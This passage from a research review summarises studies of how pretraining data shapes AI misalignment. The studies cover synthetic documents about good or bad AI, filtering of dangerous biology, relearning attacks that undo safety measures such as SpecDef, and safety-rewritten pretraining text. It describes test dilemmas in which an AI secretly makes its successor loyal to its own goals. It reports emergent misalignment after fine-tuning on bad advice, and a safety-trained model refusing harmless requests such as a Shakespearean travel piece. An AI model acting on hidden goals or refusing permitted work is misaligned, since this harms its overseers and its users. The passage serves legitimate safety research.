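The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, an AI designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had generated about 2,800 synthetic documents of each kind on similar scenarios. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so they tested whether any effect extended to scenarios the documents didn't cover.

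All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, using nearly the same data as OLMo 3's Instruct line, including its safety examples. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the 2,671 questions.

| Model | Pretrained | After SFT and DPO, no system prompt | Told it is an AI assistant | Told it is helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
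| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Bad-AI | 50.8% | 26.9% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Good-AI | 9.2% | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |

About 60% to 80% of the gap between the unfiltered and good-AI models remained after post-training. The gap was 35.5 percentage points before SFT and DPO. Afterwards it was 21.7 points without a system prompt and 28.6 points with the "AI assistant" prompt, which is closest to the wording used for the pretrained models. Filtering alone had a smaller effect, which fell from 13.8 points to between 4.1 and 9.6. On the questions without matching documents, the good-AI model chose the misaligned action 9.6% of the time after post-training, compared with 29.2% for the unfiltered model.

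The bad-AI model was the worst of the four before post-training but better than the unfiltered model afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can more easily correct behaviour that a model has learnt to represent well. However, when they added the bad-AI documents only near the end of pretraining, the rate was 67% to 74% before SFT and DPO and about 45% afterwards. Both results were worse than the unfiltered model's, and they have no clear explanation for why the timing mattered so much. Good-AI documents also worked when added at the very end, with about a tenth as much synthetic text, and the rate after post-training was 15.2%.

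Random guessing would give a rate of 50%, so the unfiltered model's 44.7% was only slightly better than chance. The model may have understood the questions poorly rather than favoured misaligned actions. If so, the good-AI documents may have worked partly by teaching it which actions count as aligned. But better understanding can't explain everything, because the late bad-AI documents pushed the rate above 50%.

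Without a system prompt, the finished OLMo 3 7B chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, close to the good-AI model's 13.2%, although Tice and colleagues had added nothing to its pretraining data. It had trained on about ten times as much text as the good-AI model and had also gone through reinforcement learning. Models with more training may therefore gain less from this method.

### Later training on harmless and harmful data

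Tice and colleagues next trained the models on 1.86 million harmless conversations of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The misalignment rates stayed near their post-training levels. This is evidence against the elasticity theory of Ji and colleagues, which predicts a return towards pretrained behaviour. The bad-AI model is the best test because post-training had cut its misalignment rate by almost half, and this rate did not return to its earlier level.

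The good-AI documents lowered the model's usual rate of misaligned choices but did not protect it from emergent misalignment after harmful fine-tuning. The researchers trained each of the four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. After training on risky financial advice, the good-AI model recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

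The good-AI documents also had a limited effect on general character. On multiple-choice tests, the pretrained good-AI model scored lower than the unfiltered one for Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but SFT and DPO removed most of the differences between the models. Tice and colleagues also tried adding fiction, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion, but it reduced misalignment much less than documents about the kinds of dilemma in the test did. The good-AI documents seem to have taught the model how an AI should act in certain situations more than they made its character kinder.

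### Removing dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered pretraining data to keep dangerous knowledge out of models of the same size. Their stronger filter rejected any document with at least two terms from a list of specialist biology vocabulary, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. They tested the models with harmless questions on related biology, as a stand-in for knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

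The original test was easy to exploit, since always choosing the longest answer would score 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the model rated each answer without seeing the others. On this version the filtered models scored close to chance, while their scores on subjects other than biology did not fall.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained the filtered models on scientific papers about the missing subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted relearning better than models with any of the post-training defences tested, which usually fail within a few hundred steps.

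Filtering seems to slow relearning but not prevent it. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retested the strongly filtered model, and the result depended on how aggressively they trained it. In one test, it failed to reach a score of 60% within 510 steps. In a more aggressive one, it passed 60% after about 126 steps, compared with about 10 for an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. The two studies retrained and tested the model differently, so the 126 steps don't directly contradict the 10,000.

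O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many for a determined adversary. They think good training material may be harder to obtain than computing power. The fairly harmless dataset and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce.

They also tried adding false biology to the training text, but this did not clearly improve on filtering and often raised the models' test scores. The researchers suspect the false documents made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them guess the answers.

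### Hardening finished weights

Filtering is expensive because it has to happen before pretraining. Altering a finished model so that it resists retraining costs less. One method, circuit breaking, trains a network so that harmful text produces activations perpendicular to those it produced in the original model. This is meant to scramble the information that later layers would use.

O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering against ordinary questions and adversarial prompts. But circuit breaking quickly failed when they trained the model on Wikipedia articles, while the same training had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores. Filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer, whereas circuit breaking usually prevented this. Combining the methods gave better protection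 than either alone, but no model held up when the researchers both retrained it and supplied a passage with the answer.

Rosati and colleagues tested nine earlier ways of suppressing knowledge in Llama 3.1 8B, including circuit breaking. At ordinary training speeds, every model relearned the biology in fewer than 100 steps. They then developed their own defence, SpecDef, which alters the weights so that the model gives almost the same answers but becomes very hard to train.

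SpecDef works by increasing the curvature of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Suppose the loss depends on one parameter and equals $\tfrac{1}{2}Le^2$, where $e$ is the parameter's distance from its best value and $L$ is the curvature. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the distance to

$$e \leftarrow (1-\eta L)\,e$$

With $L$ = 1 and $\eta$ = 0.1, each step reduces the distance by 10%. If the defence raises $L$ to 1,000, the same learning rate multiplies the distance by −99, so the parameter moves further away at every step. Training is then stable only if $\eta$ is below 0.002. With a high enough curvature, the permitted updates are too small to have any effect.

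In tests on models with up to 20 billion parameters, a strong enough version of SpecDef made standard retraining break down at every learning rate tried. But Rosati and colleagues proved that someone with enough expertise can undo SpecDef and a broad class of similar defences, using resources that grow only in proportion to the model's size. They therefore recommend such defences for preventing accidental misuse, not for stopping skilled adversaries. SpecDef also obstructs harmless fine-tuning, which is one of the main reasons people want open weights.

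The proof concerns defences that slow training by reshaping the weights. It does not cover filtering the pretraining data, which leaves the model with more to learn.

### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce compliance with harmful requests by changing how pretraining text presents harmful subjects. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5, then had a language model rewrite moderately harmful text to give more context. For example, a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They turned the most harmful text into dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request, and into educational articles about why the request was wrong. They also inserted a marker into unsafe passages so that the model would learn to distinguish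 them from safe ones.

The models each had 1.7 billion parameters. Before any post-training, the ordinary model completed harmful prompts 44% of the time and the safety-pretrained model 11%. Instruction tuning with safety examples made both look safe, but the difference returned after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. The ordinary model then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests and the safety-pretrained model with 8.4%.

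To see which changes mattered, Maini and colleagues added them one at a time and repeated the test after the mathematics training:

| Pretraining data | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Markers in unsafe passages added | About 8% |

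Training on only the safest text raised the model's failure rate by five points. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model with no experience of harmful text can't learn how to respond to it. But the increase is small and may be partly chance, since Chang and colleagues found that failure rates can vary between pretraining runs even with the same data. The fall from 38.8% to about 8% is much harder to explain by chance.

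The mathematics problems contained no harmful answers, so the ordinary model's compliance with harmful requests was latent after its safety training. The safety-pretrained model had less latent compliance to recover. This is good evidence that pretraining affects how much harmful compliance remains latent in a model that refuses, but we can infer little from it about malice when nobody has asked for harm.

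Maini and colleagues found no rise in mistaken refusals on 300 harmless requests that sound risky, but *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives examples of their model refusing to write about a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare and to design an advertisement for nappies. Its own method adds regular reflections on safety to pretraining text. On a test of harmful completions, this reduced a pretrained model's failure rate from 9.89% to 2.92%, and to 1.01% in another version.

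The best time to introduce such interventions is uncertain. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared starting them after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, using the same data sources. Starting at 20% or 60%, after an initial phase on safe text alone, often made models most robust, especially after harmless fine-tuning. Starting immediately made it easier to steer models towards safe answers during generation.

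### Why a character is harder to leave out than a fact

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove knowledge but not general tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to help with harm. A specialist fact is precise and appears in few documents, and a model that isn't trained on those documents usually can't infer the fact from other text. Learning one missing fact also does little to supply the rest, so someone who wants to restore the knowledge has to provide most of it again.

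A model can learn a malicious character from a wide range of documents, since cruelty, lies and revenge are common in novels, histories and news reports. Vetter and colleagues found that many of the documents that most strongly activate harmful persona features describe fictional villains. Filtering would also have to begin almost at the start of pretraining, because a usable evil vector appeared in OLMo 3 after 0.22% of pretraining.

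A model pretrained on text without villains would probably still learn what hurts people, because it needs this knowledge to give good advice. It could become malicious by using the same knowledge to hurt people. Malice also generalises from a few examples, unlike factual knowledge. A few hundred examples of bad advice made OLMo 3 7B-SFT misaligned on many unrelated subjects, whereas a few hundred facts about viruses would not teach a model most of virology.

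The available experiments fit this explanation. O'Brien and colleagues retested a filtered model from Maini and colleagues' project and found it only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than an unfiltered one. It was also particularly vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. But nobody has removed malice from pretraining text as thoroughly as O'Brien and colleagues removed biology, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. A direct test would pretrain one model on ordinary fiction and history and another on the same text with the malicious characters removed, then compare how much bad advice it takes to corrupt each.

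### Testing causes by training from scratch

Tests on a finished model can show that harmful behaviour returns easily, but not which part of training produced it. Tice and colleagues changed the pretraining text and kept the model design and post-training the same, so any differences between their models must come from the changed text or from chance.

Emergent misalignment does not seem to require much exposure to stories about malicious AI. The filtered model was trained on very little text about rogue AI, yet training on bad advice made it misaligned about as easily as the other models. Emergent misalignment may instead draw on text about malicious people, most of which the filter left in place.

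To judge whether a behaviour was latent or newly taught, researchers also need a comparison model that never learnt it, which they can get by training one from scratch.

However, the evidence comes from small models. Maini and colleagues' models had 1.7 billion parameters, and even the 6.9-billion-parameter models could not handle the long agentic tasks in which many current models misbehave. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* cost about $35,000 to train, so Tice and colleagues trained only one on each mixture of data. A difference as large as 45% against 9% is unlikely to be due to chance, but some of the smaller differences may be.

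The experiments also measure only biological knowledge, harmful compliance and choices in dilemmas about AI. The three main studies do not report how often their models give malicious answers to ordinary questions before harmful fine-tuning, so they can't show whether different pretraining data would make a harmful persona rarer or harder to bring out.

Changing the data can also remove useful knowledge from a model. O'Brien and colleagues removed biology that is useful in medicine as well as in weapons. The filter in *Alignment Pretraining* caught a podcast transcript in which a guest speculated about conflict with a second human-like species. In that paper, filtering hardly changed the model's average score on seven general tests, but adding the good-AI documents throughout pretraining lowered it from 49% to 45% and lowered the score on a test of easy science questions from 85% to 74%.
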